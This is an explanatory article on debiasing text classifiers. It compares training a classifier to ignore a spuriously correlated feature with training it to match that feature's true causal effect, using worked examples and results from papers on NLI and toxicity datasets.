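# Training text classifiers to match a feature's true effect on the label instead of ignoring the feature

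## What debiasing a text classifier means, and three possible targets

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, usually with a probability attached. Companies and researchers use classifiers to sort film reviews into positive and negative, flag toxic comments, or judge whether one sentence contradicts another. To build one, developers collect thousands of texts, ask people to label them, and adjust a neural network until its outputs agree with the labels. Classifiers built this way often give too much weight to a word or trait that happens to accompany a label in the training data. Debiasing is the general name for changes to the procedure that are meant to correct this fault.

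Most debiasing methods aim to make the classifier ignore a given word or trait. An alternative is to estimate how much that word or trait actually changes the correct label, and train the classifier to change its prediction by the same amount.

### How ordinary training picks up a spurious correlation

Ordinary training, which research papers call empirical risk minimisation or ERM, chooses the network's parameters θ so that the average error over the n training examples is as small as possible:

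minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(z_i), y_i)

Here z_i is a text, y_i is its label, f_θ(z_i) is the classifier's output, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label. Any pattern that helps lower the average penalty is useful under this formula, whether it determines the label or is only correlated with it.

The standard example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote many of the sentences in the datasets for this task, and an easy way to write a contradiction was to negate the sentence they were given. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are therefore especially common in pairs labeled "contradiction". In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier built on the language model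 BERT on 206,175 sentence pairs. They split the data into six groups by label and by whether a negation word was present. Only 1,521 training pairs combined a negation word with the label "follows from". The classifier fitted the training data almost perfectly in every group, but on new pairs its accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in its worst group.

A yes/no label and a yes/no feature give four such groups. The correlation holds in the two majority groups (feature present and label positive, or feature absent and label negative) and fails in the two smaller, minority groups. Overall accuracy can stay high while accuracy in the minority groups falls sharply, so researchers also report the worst group's accuracy, or the average group accuracy, which weights all groups equally. Memorisation seems to be part of the failure. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*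 (2025) documents a much wider gap between training and test accuracy in minority groups than in majority groups.

The problem persists. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested BERT on CivilComments, a large collection of online comments with toxicity labels. Accuracy was 92.6% on average but 59.0% in the worst of sixteen groups, each combining a toxicity label with one of eight demographic identities.

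Classifiers often rely on a shortcut even when a more reliable cue is available. According to *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (2023), models trained in the ordinary way still use shortcuts in tasks where some other feature determines the label perfectly. A classifier can also fail to use a feature that is strongly associated with the label. Ravuru and Srivastava found that having "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second multiplied the odds of a label by ten, but they detected no reliance on this pattern in either of the two classifiers they tested.

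Let T be the feature of interest, equal to 1 if it is present in a text and 0 if it is absent, and let X be everything else in the text. The classifier's learned effect for a given text is f(X, 1) − f(X, 0), the change in its output when T goes from 0 to 1 and X stays the same. A counterfactual input is a copy of a text with only T switched.

Many papers reserve the term "spurious correlation" for patterns that have no causal relation to the label at all. That would exclude the word "never", since negating a sentence can create a contradiction. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish associations that come from a common cause of the feature and the label from those that come from the feature's real effect on the label. Both sources can be present at once, as they are with negation. The term is therefore more useful if it covers any association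 that is at least partly due to something other than the feature's effect on the label.

### Ways of removing a feature's influence

The simplest remedy is to delete the word or replace it with a neutral placeholder. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) call the placeholder version "blindness" in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. They warn that a classifier may still pick up the same information from other words that tend to appear with the removed word.

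Balancing and reweighting change how much different kinds of examples count in training, without editing the texts. Developers discard examples until the feature and the label are statistically independent, or give errors on minority-group examples more weight. Group DRO, the method Sagawa and colleagues tested, minimises the error of the worst-performing group. With early stopping, it raised worst-group accuracy on the sentence pairs from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. Such methods require knowing the groups, which *Let Samples Speak* (2025) points out are often unknown in practice.

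Erasure is meant to remove the feature from the internal representation, the list of numbers into which the network converts a text before its last layer picks a label. The best-known technique is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the feature from the representation, projects the representation onto the directions that this classifier does not use, and repeats until no linear classifier can do better than guessing the feature's most common value. This removes only the information that a linear classifier can use. In the paper's test on word vectors, INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at recovering gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still recovered it 85.0% of the time.

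A further method adds counterfactual inputs to the training data with their labels unchanged. Garg and colleagues had a toxicity classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Adding copies of training comments with one identity word exchanged for another, under the original label, pushes the two outputs together. (Researchers also use "counterfactual augmentation" for a different practice, which *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses: editing a text until its correct label flips.)

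Deletion and unchanged-label copies both have a target effect of zero. The formal version of this target is counterfactual invariance, which *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) introduces as the requirement that changing an irrelevant part of the input should not change the prediction. Applying this requirement depends on deciding which parts are irrelevant. Garg and colleagues recognized this difficulty and used the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for pairs of texts that differ in one word and should have different labels.

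Balancing aims to remove the correlation between T and the label, which is a different goal from the others, although papers tend to list them together. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a small artificial grammar to show that zero correlation and zero effect are separate requirements. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a positive label without causing it. Conversely, if negated phrases are equally common in positive and negative reviews, negation alone doesn't predict the label, but adding or removing it can still reverse a review's meaning.

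### The rival proposal: match the true effect

Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, propose that the learned effect should equal the feature's true effect on the label. They argue that a feature that really affects the label is sometimes the best clue available, and a classifier trained to ignore it loses that clue. An example is a numeric rating in a film review whose prose is ambiguous. Zero is still the right target if the true effect is zero, and a developer may also choose it for fairness even when the labels in the dataset suggest a nonzero effect.

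They define the true effect as the change in the correct label when the feature changes and all other parts of the input stay constant. In causal inference this is a conditional effect, since it belongs to one particular text x:

τ(x) = E[Y | X = x, do(T = 1)] − E[Y | X = x, do(T = 0)]

Y is the label, coded 1 or 0, and E stands for the expected value. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means that somebody sets T to the given value, as opposed to merely finding texts where it has that value. The average effect, also called the average treatment effect or ATE, is the mean of the conditional effects over all texts:

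τ = E[τ(X)]

Bansal and Sharma start from the conditional effect but estimate the average effect, a single number τ per feature, which they use as the training target. Using the average is harmless if the feature has the same effect in every text, but if the effect varies, a classifier can match τ and still respond wrongly to individual texts.

Estimating either quantity from existing texts requires an account of how the texts and labels were produced. Bansal and Sharma assume a causal graph in which a writer's intent C, such as to praise a film, produces both the feature T and the rest of the text X, so arrows run from C to T and X. Annotators then read the whole text and assign the label Y, so arrows run from T and X to Y. The graph has no arrow from C to Y because annotators can learn the writer's intent only through the text.

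In this graph, T and Y are connected by two paths. The first is the arrow from T to Y, which is the effect in question. The second goes from T back to the writer's intent, C, then forward to the rest of the text, X, and on to the label, Y. A writer who wants to praise the film is more likely to include T and to use admiring adjectives, and those adjectives lead to a positive label. C is a confounder, a common cause that makes T and X occur together. C can't be observed directly, but it doesn't need to be, because texts with the same X have the same adjectives whatever the writer intended. Among those texts, the second path can't make the labels differ, so any remaining difference in labels between texts with T and texts without it must come from T.

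The absence of an arrow from C to Y is an important assumption. Eisenstein notes that the direction of causation in such tasks is open to dispute, since a writer may have the label in mind before writing. If the writer also supplies the label, as when a reviewer gives a star rating, intent can affect the label without passing through the text, and holding X fixed no longer blocks every confounding path. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) has to assume that readers perceive the property the writer intended. That assumption is safe for the presence of a word but much less so for a tone such as politeness.

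### An example with numbers

Suppose the rest of each text is either favourable or unfavourable, and each kind makes up half of all texts. T occurs in 90% of favourable texts and 10% of unfavourable ones. The chances of a positive label are as follows.

| Rest of the text (X) | Share of all texts, with T | Share of all texts, without T | Chance of positive label, with T | Chance of positive label, without T |
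|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 45% | 5% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unfavourable | 5% | 45% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Someone who compares all texts containing T with all texts lacking it finds a very large difference. Of the texts with T, nine in ten are favourable, and of those without it, one in ten:

P(Y = 1 | T = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

P(Y = 1 | T = 0) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

The raw difference is 0.66, but T adds only 0.10 in each row of the table, so the conditional effect is 0.10 for both kinds of text and the average effect is also 0.10. The other 0.56 arises because favourable texts are more common where T is present (0.9 against 0.1, a difference of 0.8) and their probability of being positive is 0.7 higher whether or not T is present, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

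The three possible targets for the learned effect are therefore 0.66, 0 and 0.10. A classifier learns an effect of 0.66 if it uses T as a stand-in for the rest of the text, though hardly anyone would choose that target on purpose. Ordinary training can produce any effect between 0.10 and 0.66, depending on how well the network extracts the information in X. The removal methods aim for 0, and Bansal and Sharma's proposal aims for 0.10.

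Balancing the label and the feature achieves none of the three targets. Suppose a developer reweights these texts so that all four combinations of label and feature are equally common. The weighted share of positive labels is then about 65% with T and 95% without it among favourable texts, and about 5% with T and 35% without it among unfavourable texts. A classifier that made full use of X would learn an effect of roughly −0.30, treating T as evidence against a positive label. T and Y are uncorrelated after the reweighting only because this negative effect offsets the positive association that remains through X. Favourable texts make up about 75% of the texts with T and 25% of those without it, and they are more likely to be positive by about 0.60, so the association through X is 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30. Recovering the 0.10 requires balancing T against the rest of the text, which is harder because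 X, unlike the label, is not a single number.

That job also depends on the two 5% cells of the table. Overlap is the condition that every kind of text could occur both with and without the feature, or 0 < P(T = 1 | X = x) < 1 for every x. If T appeared in all favourable texts and in no unfavourable ones, the data would show only two rates of positive labels, 0.9 with T and 0.1 without it. The gap of 0.80 might be due to T, the rest of the text, or any mixture of the two, and more data of the same kind would not settle which. The estimate becomes imprecise well before overlap fails completely. With 1,000 texts in the proportions of the table, the estimated effect of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.04. If T occurred in 99% of favourable texts and 1% of unfavourable ones, only ten texts would break the pattern, and the standard error would be about 0.13, which is larger than the effect.

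Overlap easily fails in real texts, which do not come in just two kinds. For example, Bansal and Sharma note that a happy anecdote will almost never contain the word "kill". Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, describe a more basic problem with estimating whether polite emails get faster replies. Adjusting for the entire email also adjusts for its politeness, so the probability of T given the text is always 0 or 1, and no polite email has a comparable impolite one. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, bound how much overlap can remain. If the best possible predictor of T from the analyst's summary of the text is wrong only 1% of the time, then at most 10% of documents have between a 0.1 and a 0.9 chance of containing the feature. For features that consist of identifiable words, they propose masking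 those words before computing the summary.

Adjusting for less of the text brings back the confounding. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) treats this as the central trade-off, because a rich representation of the text destroys overlap while a poor one omits things that influence the outcome. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, also find that a poor approximation of the rest of the text biases the estimate. Even if a true effect of 0.10 exists in a real dataset, it may be impossible to recover, and estimators for text are largely attempts to deal with this problem.

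The average effect can hide differences between texts. If T instead added 0.20 to the chance of a positive label in unfavourable texts and nothing in favourable ones, its average effect would still be 0.10. A classifier that responded to T by 0.10 everywhere would match that average exactly but be wrong about T's effect in every text.

How much the choice of target matters for accuracy is a separate question. Go back to the original numbers and take a classifier that relies on T alone, calling a text positive whenever T is present. It is right 83% of the time, with a perfect score in the majority groups and zero in the minority groups, for an average group accuracy of 50%. A classifier that uses X fully and disregards T gives favourable texts a 0.89 chance of being positive and unfavourable ones 0.11. It is right 89% of the time, and its average group accuracy is about 72%. (Even this classifier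 gets only 47% of the minority groups right, because more than half of the texts there received a label that goes against the rest of the text. A low score in those groups is not by itself proof of reliance on T.)

Raising the learned effect from 0 to the true 0.10 makes the predicted probabilities more exact but changes no decisions, since favourable texts stay above 0.5 and unfavourable ones stay below it. Accuracy would improve only on texts whose other wording makes the two labels about equally likely, for example where the chance of a positive label is 0.45 without T and 0.55 with it. If a dataset has few such texts, a classifier that matches the true effect and one that ignores the feature will have nearly the same accuracy.

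## Director names and negation words: when zero effect is right and when it is wrong

Joshi and colleagues use two examples to argue that research on spurious correlations groups together features that need different treatment. The first is the review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", which stays positive if another director's name replaces Spielberg's. In the second, the sentence "The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", but if someone blanks out the word "not", a reader can no longer tell what the label should be. Both kinds of word can be correlated with a label in the training data, but a classifier can safely ignore only the director's name.

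Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, had earlier proposed a similar test. To tell genuine correlations from spurious ones, they estimated how likely the label is to change when a word is replaced with another. They did this by looking for training sentences with similar wording around a different word. A limited training set often lacks good matches, so they also relied on a few words that a person had marked as spurious or genuine, and trained a second classifier to sort the rest.

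### Necessity and sufficiency

Joshi and colleagues describe a feature by two probabilities, which they borrow from the literature on causation. Let y be a label such as "contradiction", and let Y(T = 0) and Y(T = 1) be the labels a text would receive without and with the feature. For a given rest of the text x, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are:

PN(x) = P(Y(T = 0) ≠ y | X = x, T = 1, Y = y)

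PS(x) = P(Y(T = 1) = y | X = x, T = 0, Y ≠ y)

PN is the chance that a text with both the feature and the label would lose the label if the feature were removed. PS is the chance that a text with neither would gain the label if the feature were added. To remove a word, Joshi and colleagues replace it with a random other word that fits the sentence. A director's name has low PN and low PS. "Not" has a high PN for contradiction but a low PS, because it produces a contradiction only with the right surrounding words. The sentence "the movie is brilliant" has a high PS, because adding it to a neutral review will probably make the review positive. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, and they concede that this makes almost every feature of language spurious to some degree. PN separates irrelevant features from necessary ones.

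Both probabilities vary with the context. If the first sentence is "The woman was happy" and the second is "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'", the contradiction comes from "angrily", and removing "not" wouldn't change the label. A film title usually has no effect on a review's label, but it does in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

PN and PS are related to the conditional effect τ(x) but are not the same thing. Suppose that the causal graph from the previous section holds and that T never turns a positive label into a negative one. Then, for the positive label:

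PN(x) = τ(x) / P(Y = 1 | X = x, T = 1)

PS(x) = τ(x) / P(Y = 0 | X = x, T = 0)

In the earlier numerical example, T added 0.10 to the chance of a positive label in every text. For favourable texts, where the chance rose from 0.8 to 0.9, PN is 0.10 / 0.9, or about 0.11, and PS is 0.10 / 0.2 = 0.5. For unfavourable texts, where it rose from 0.1 to 0.2, PN is 0.5 and PS is about 0.11. A word can therefore have the same effect in every text and still be much more necessary in some texts than in others.

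To estimate PN, Joshi and colleagues had a language model fill in replacement words and then labelled the altered examples themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for word overlap (the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first) and 0 for punctuation. With only 20 examples, the true value for negation words could easily be 0.6 or 0.9, but it is clearly not 0.

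### Shortcuts with no effect on the label

If a feature never changes the label, removing it and matching its true effect lead to the same target, zero. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, measured what a classifier gains and loses by giving up such features. They used invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which requires training data from at least two sources, called environments, where the spurious correlation differs in strength. IRM minimises:

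Σ over e: [R_e(f) + λ · s_e²]

R_e(f) is the classifier's average error in environment e, s_e is the rate at which that error changes as we scale up all the classifier's outputs slightly, and λ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose a word agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. A classifier that relies on the word will be too confident in the 70% environment and not confident enough in the 90% one, so rescaling its outputs would reduce the error in each. The slopes s_e are therefore nonzero, and the penalty is large.

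The three tasks were to judge whether a book review was helpful, sort news articles by topic, and tell thriller films from romances by their plot descriptions. Grunenwald and colleagues created three kinds of shortcut in each task, either by inserting artificial tokens or by discarding examples until a trait correlated with the label. On new texts with the same correlation as the training data, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training. On texts with the correlation reversed, it was 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate. The largest gain was on film plots, where IRM was 72.8% accurate and ordinary training 14.7%. In that case, IRM was 2.2 points less accurate when the correlation was unchanged.

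This is good evidence for a zero target when the true effect is zero and the correlation may not last. But inverting the correlation is a harsh test, and if the correlation persisted after deployment, ordinary training would be more accurate. The setting was also artificially simple. Grunenwald and colleagues left the language model DistilBERT unchanged and trained only a linear layer on top of it, and it is uncertain whether IRM does as well when the whole network is trained.

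Their test with actors' names comes closest to the director example. They inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. After ordinary training, accuracy was 75.9% on unaltered reviews and 57.4% on reviews with a misleading name. With a strong IRM penalty, the figures were 71.6% and 67.1%. The penalty made the classifier much less sensitive to the names, which is the right goal here because their true effect is zero, but it also lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on unaltered reviews. This probably happened because the fixed representation mixes the names with other information about sentiment, and the penalty suppressed both. The loss is unlikely to come from giving up a useful clue, since those reviews contained no inserted name. A penalty one tenth as strong raised overall accuracy slightly, from 73.9% to 74.5%, but left most of the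 classifier's reliance on the names in place.

### What happens when word overlap is removed

Joshi and colleagues expected removing necessary features to hurt performance, because these features affect the label in combination with other words. They tested this with RoBERTa-large, a language model in the same family as BERT, on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Each pair has a premise followed by a hypothesis. Their necessary feature was word overlap between the two, which often accompanies the label "entailment" (the hypothesis follows from the premise). Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to the end of a quarter of the hypotheses so that 90% of those pairs had the label "neutral".

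In one experiment, a classifier was trained on data balanced so that feature and label were independent, and the erasure method INLP was then used to remove the feature. After about 300 rounds, word overlap was much harder to detect, and accuracy on the minority group (high overlap but no entailment) had fallen sharply. Erasing "!!" made little difference to accuracy. With negation words, accuracy held up much longer than it did with overlap, then dropped suddenly.

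The result fits the prediction, but it could also have occurred because INLP removed some general information about meaning. INLP removes about one direction per round for a yes/no feature, so by round 300 it had discarded nearly a third of the 1,024 dimensions in RoBERTa's representation. The artificial mark "!!" was far easier to isolate than overlap, which was a natural property of the sentences and spread through the representation.

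In a second experiment, they trained on one group of examples and tested on another. They trained one classifier only on pairs where more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occurred in the premise, and another only on pairs where fewer than 20% did, with all labels equally common in each group. The high-overlap classifier did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially on entailment, although overlap did not predict the label in its training data. When they split the pairs by whether they contained "!!" instead, performance was about the same across groups. Joshi and colleagues conclude that balancing makes a classifier's performance independent of an irrelevant feature but not of a necessary one. But their own explanation suggests a confounder. Entailment between similar sentences often depends on synonyms ("whole week" and "entire week"), while entailment between dissimilar ones requires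 world knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold. The high- and low-overlap groups therefore differ in much more than overlap, whereas pairs with and without "!!" are otherwise alike.

They also checked whether balancing removes a feature from the representation, by measuring how easily a linear classifier can extract it (higher scores mean easier extraction). After balancing, the score for overlap went from 3.5 to 3.6, while the score for "!!" fell from 47.6 to 10.2. This is expected for overlap, which a classifier still needs after balancing. Two methods that reweight examples instead of discarding them left "!!" almost as easy to extract as before, at 42.9 and 48.5, so the difference between the two features depends partly on the method.

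It is also harder to measure how much a classifier relies on a feature when the feature is needed to determine the label. A tester can swap a director's name and see whether the prediction changes. But deleting "not" should change the prediction, so a change doesn't show that the classifier relies on the word too much. The usual alternative is to collect examples that share the feature but differ in label. In HANS, a test set published in 2019, every hypothesis consists entirely of words from the premise, whether or not the premise entails it. RoBERTa-large was right on 99.9% of the HANS pairs with entailment and 56.2% of those without, which suggests that it relies heavily on word overlap. But on high-overlap pairs from MNLI itself, it was right on 93.6% of those without entailment. The HANS pairs involve constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences beginning with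 "Probably", so some of the errors on HANS come from unfamiliar grammar.

None of these experiments tested a classifier trained to match an estimated effect. Joshi and colleagues mention training a classifier to match PN and PS as a straightforward idea for later work, but note that it would require collecting counterfactual inputs for each feature. Bansal and Sharma cite their paper as a reason not to remove features that matter. This supports not training every feature's effect to zero, but it doesn't show whether matching an estimated effect would work better.

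### Should a single word ever predict a label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*. They argue that understanding language means combining pieces of meaning that are uninformative on their own, so a dataset for training or testing that ability should leave every single word uninformative about the label. With two labels, this means P(Y = 1 | word present) = 0.5. The rule applies even to "amazing", because a competent reader knows that the word can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They accept that someone who only wants accurate sentiment labels should use the word.

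They also explain why real datasets break the rule. If the people who write examples reject a fraction r of those that pair a word with an unexpected label, the word appears with its expected label in 1/(2 − r) of cases, or about 56% when r = 0.2. More data makes this deviation easier to detect but does not correct it. With 100 occurrences, 56% is about one standard error from 50%, and with 10,000 it is about eleven. In SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, they found significant correlations even for words like "for", "to" and "near". Given a single word as input, a classifier trained on SNLI gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability, on average, if the word was strongly correlated with that label than if it was weakly correlated.

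Joshi and colleagues reply that the correct label depends on "not", so the classifier's output should too. In their view, relying on the word is a fault only when the classifier neglects the words that "not" combines with. They are right, but this does not refute the rule about datasets, because a word can affect the label without being correlated with it, as Eisenstein pointed out.

A small example from Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, shows how:

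| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the rule holds, yet replacing "very" with "not" always reverses the label. The example is also an extreme case of an average effect hiding differences between texts, because the label changes by −1 next to "good" and by +1 next to "bad", which averages to zero. A classifier that ignores "not" and one that handles it perfectly both match this average, so only the conditional effects are informative for a word like this.

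Schwartz and Stanovsky instead use the table to argue that a classifier could memorise the four phrases without learning what "not" means, and would then get "not very good" wrong. Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words as well, then longer combinations, and a dataset balanced for every combination would leave the classifier nothing to learn. They add that full balancing would be undesirable even if it were possible, because readers rely on default assumptions when the context is incomplete. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, even though some gifts disappoint. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where they see good reason to keep a classifier from learning the default.

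Schwartz and Stanovsky accept, however, that balancing can help without being complete. For example, Gardner and colleagues show that a filtered part of SNLI, which earlier researchers had found to train better classifiers, contains far fewer word-label correlations than a random part of the same size. The argument from defaults also justifies too much, since it would equally support guessing a review's sentiment from the director's reputation. If annotators judge only the text, that reputation adds nothing once the classifier has understood the rest of the review. Schwartz and Stanovsky also show how a default can go wrong. A version of RoBERTa trained on film reviews was 99.99% confident that "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" was positive, though the sentence doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant. They recommend letting a classifier decline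 to answer in such cases.

Counterfactual invariance is a requirement on the classifier, unlike the rule about single words. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, by Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, proves that such invariance protects against certain changes between training and use. The strongest guarantee is for "purely spurious" associations, where the part of the text unaffected by the feature would be enough to predict the label if the non-causal association were gone. Under some further conditions, including a form of overlap, the best invariant classifier then also has the best worst-case performance. Otherwise, as Veitch and colleagues point out, an invariant classifier discards information even if it is useful in every setting. Joshi and colleagues object that most features of interest in language are not purely spurious.

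One experiment by Veitch and colleagues looks at first like a counterexample to Joshi's claim about negation. On MNLI they added a penalty for any difference between the classifier's outputs on pairs with and without negation words, comparing only pairs with the same label. Accuracy in the worst group rose substantially and overall accuracy fell only slightly. But this penalty does not force the effect of "not" to zero. A classifier that labelled every pair correctly, and depended on "not" to do so, would incur no penalty at all, because its outputs would be identical within each label. (They chose this version because crowd workers had received the label first and then written the sentence.)

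Eisenstein proposes focusing on features that are correlated with the label but do not affect it, such as the names of actors. Identifying these features takes knowledge of the task. Neither the rule about single words nor counterfactual invariance singles out negation by itself. A developer could balance the data so that negated phrases are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but could just as well use negation to make "delicious" uninformative. Relying on knowledge of the task is difficult because experts disagree. Joshi and colleagues consider word overlap and negation necessary for judging entailment, while Ravuru and Srivastava call both "logically independent" of the correct answer.

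### An effect on the model is not an effect on the label

In Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, a language model proposes possible shortcuts as short pieces of code. UNMASK keeps those that correlate with a label and tests whether a classifier uses them. For each shortcut, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the feature without changing the correct label. A program confirms that the feature is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. In a manual check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept their label. Removing word overlap (more than two shared words) lowered the predicted probability of entailment by 15.0 points on average. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by 7.9 points.

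These figures measure overlap's effect on the classifier's output, not on the correct label. The rewriting keeps the correct label the same, so a perfect classifier would show no change, and the 15 points are an error. A developer who used them as a training target would teach the classifier its own mistake. Measuring a feature's effect on the label requires changing the feature, allowing the label to change, and asking people to label the result, as Joshi and colleagues did on a small scale. Even for the classifier, 15 points is an upper limit on the effect of overlap alone, because UNMASK removes several shortcuts at once when they occur together, and no rewrite can leave everything else in a sentence unchanged.

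Words such as "awesome" and "stupid" help determine whether a film review is positive. But when Ravuru and Srivastava applied the same UNMASK test to 13 groups of sentiment words in two review datasets, predictions changed by less than one point on average, and no group counted as a shortcut. The rewrites had to preserve the sentiment, so they conveyed it with other words.

The disagreement about overlap and negation has a similar source. Changing "did not succeed" to "failed" removes the negation word but keeps the label the same, which makes negation look irrelevant. Deleting only "not" can reverse the label, which makes negation look necessary. The conditional effect corresponds to the deletion. Word overlap has no equivalent edit, because lowering it requires putting different words in the sentence. Joshi and colleagues start from "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid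 the doctor". Changing the second sentence to "The teacher paid the doctor" destroys the entailment, while "An actor paid the doctor" preserves it. The effect of overlap therefore depends on which replacement words are allowed, and their estimate of 0.7 comes from random ones.

Erasing these features from a trained classifier still lowered accuracy in UNMASK's tests, whichever view of their role is correct. Ravuru and Srivastava erased the shortcuts they had confirmed in BERT with LEACE, which removes linear information about a feature in a single step. Accuracy on MNLI fell by about 15 points. Another method reweighted the examples and trained BERT alongside a simple model that used only the shortcuts. It raised accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points and lowered it on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. On CivilComments, however, where most of the confirmed shortcuts were mentions of social groups, LEACE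 raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4%.

Automatic methods have not settled whether negation is a shortcut or part of the task either. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a system that searches for shortcuts and then asks a language model whether each is part of the task. The system did not confirm negation as a shortcut on MNLI in any of five runs. In one run its filter classed negation as "core", and in another the statistical evidence did not reach the required threshold. A variant restricted to word sequences found a significant pattern for "no" in all three runs, but a second language model rejected 8 to 12% of the edits, too many to pass the system's check.

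## A planted word with a known effect: how the effect is estimated

Matching a feature's true effect requires an estimate of that effect, and on real text the estimate can't be checked against the true value. Gui and Veitch studied complaints that consumers had filed with a US financial regulator. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a reply within 15 days. After adjusting for the rest of the text, Gui and Veitch estimated that politeness made a timely reply 20 percentage points more likely. The adjusted estimate is more plausible, but nobody knows whether the same complaints would have received timely replies if they had been written in a different tone.

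To test an estimator, researchers plant a word in real texts and change some of the labels according to a rule they choose, so they know the word's effect. An estimator that fails this test is unlikely to work on real words, though one that passes may still fail on them.

### How Bansal and Sharma planted a word

Bansal and Sharma used CivilComments, a collection of online comments. Most are non-toxic, so they first resampled the collection to make toxic and non-toxic comments equally common.

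They then needed a stand-in for the writer's intent, the confounder in their causal graph. They briefly trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to predict toxicity, and recorded its yes/no verdict W for each comment. W agreed with the real label about 78% of the time. They set T equal to W, except in a random fraction ε of the comments, where they set it to the opposite value. Comments with T = 1 got the word "Treated" at the front, and the others got "Untreated". Finally, they drew a new label Y′ for each comment, with

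P(Y′ = 1) = (1 − τ)Y + τT

where Y is the original label (1 for toxic). This means that the new label copies T with probability τ and otherwise copies the original label. Switching T from 0 to 1 raises the probability of a positive label from (1 − τ)Y to (1 − τ)Y + τ, so the true effect is exactly τ in every comment.

The fraction ε sets the amount of overlap. When ε is 5%, a comment with W = 1 has a 95% chance of starting with "Treated", and a comment with W = 0 has a 5% chance. This makes the confounding strong. If W is 1 for half of the comments, about 75% of the "Treated" comments were originally toxic, compared with 25% of the "Untreated" ones. With a true effect of 0.10, the raw difference in the new labels is about 0.55.

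### The direct estimate and its correction

The simplest estimator starts with a classifier g, trained in the ordinary way. It runs every text through g twice, once with each value of T, and averages the differences:

Direct estimate = (1/n) Σ [g(X_i, 1) − g(X_i, 0)]

This is g's average learned effect, which equals the true effect if g is right about both versions of each text. But if g has learned a spurious correlation, the direct estimate includes the resulting error.

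A doubly robust estimate adds a correction based on the errors that g makes on the actual labels:

Doubly robust estimate = direct estimate + (1/n) Σ α(Z_i) · (Y_i − g(Z_i))

Z_i is the whole text, including T, and Y_i − g(Z_i) is the residual, the part of the label that g did not predict. The weight α depends on the propensity e(X) = P(T = 1 | X), the chance that a text with content X contains the feature. α is 1/e(X) for texts with the feature and −1/(1 − e(X)) for texts without it.

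Texts get the largest weights when they contain T but similar texts usually don't, or the reverse. Suppose a text contains T but only 5% of similar texts do. Its weight is 1/0.05 = 20, because it counts for itself and for 19 similar texts without T. If 95% of similar texts contained T, its weight would be about 1.05.

The numerical example from the first section shows how the correction works. In that example, T occurs in 90% of favourable texts and 10% of unfavourable ones, and its true effect is 0.10. A classifier that uses only T gives a direct estimate of 0.66.

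| Kind of text | Share of texts | Weight | True chance of positive label | Prediction | Average residual | Share × weight × residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, with T | 45% | 1.11 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| Unfavourable, with T | 5% | 10 | 0.2 | 0.83 | −0.63 | −0.315 |
| Favourable, without T | 5% | −10 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.63 | −0.315 |
| Unfavourable, without T | 45% | −1.11 | 0.1 | 0.17 | −0.07 | 0.035 |

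The last column adds up to −0.56, and 0.66 − 0.56 = 0.10. Almost all of the correction comes from the 10% of texts that break the pattern, where the classifier is badly wrong and the weights are large.

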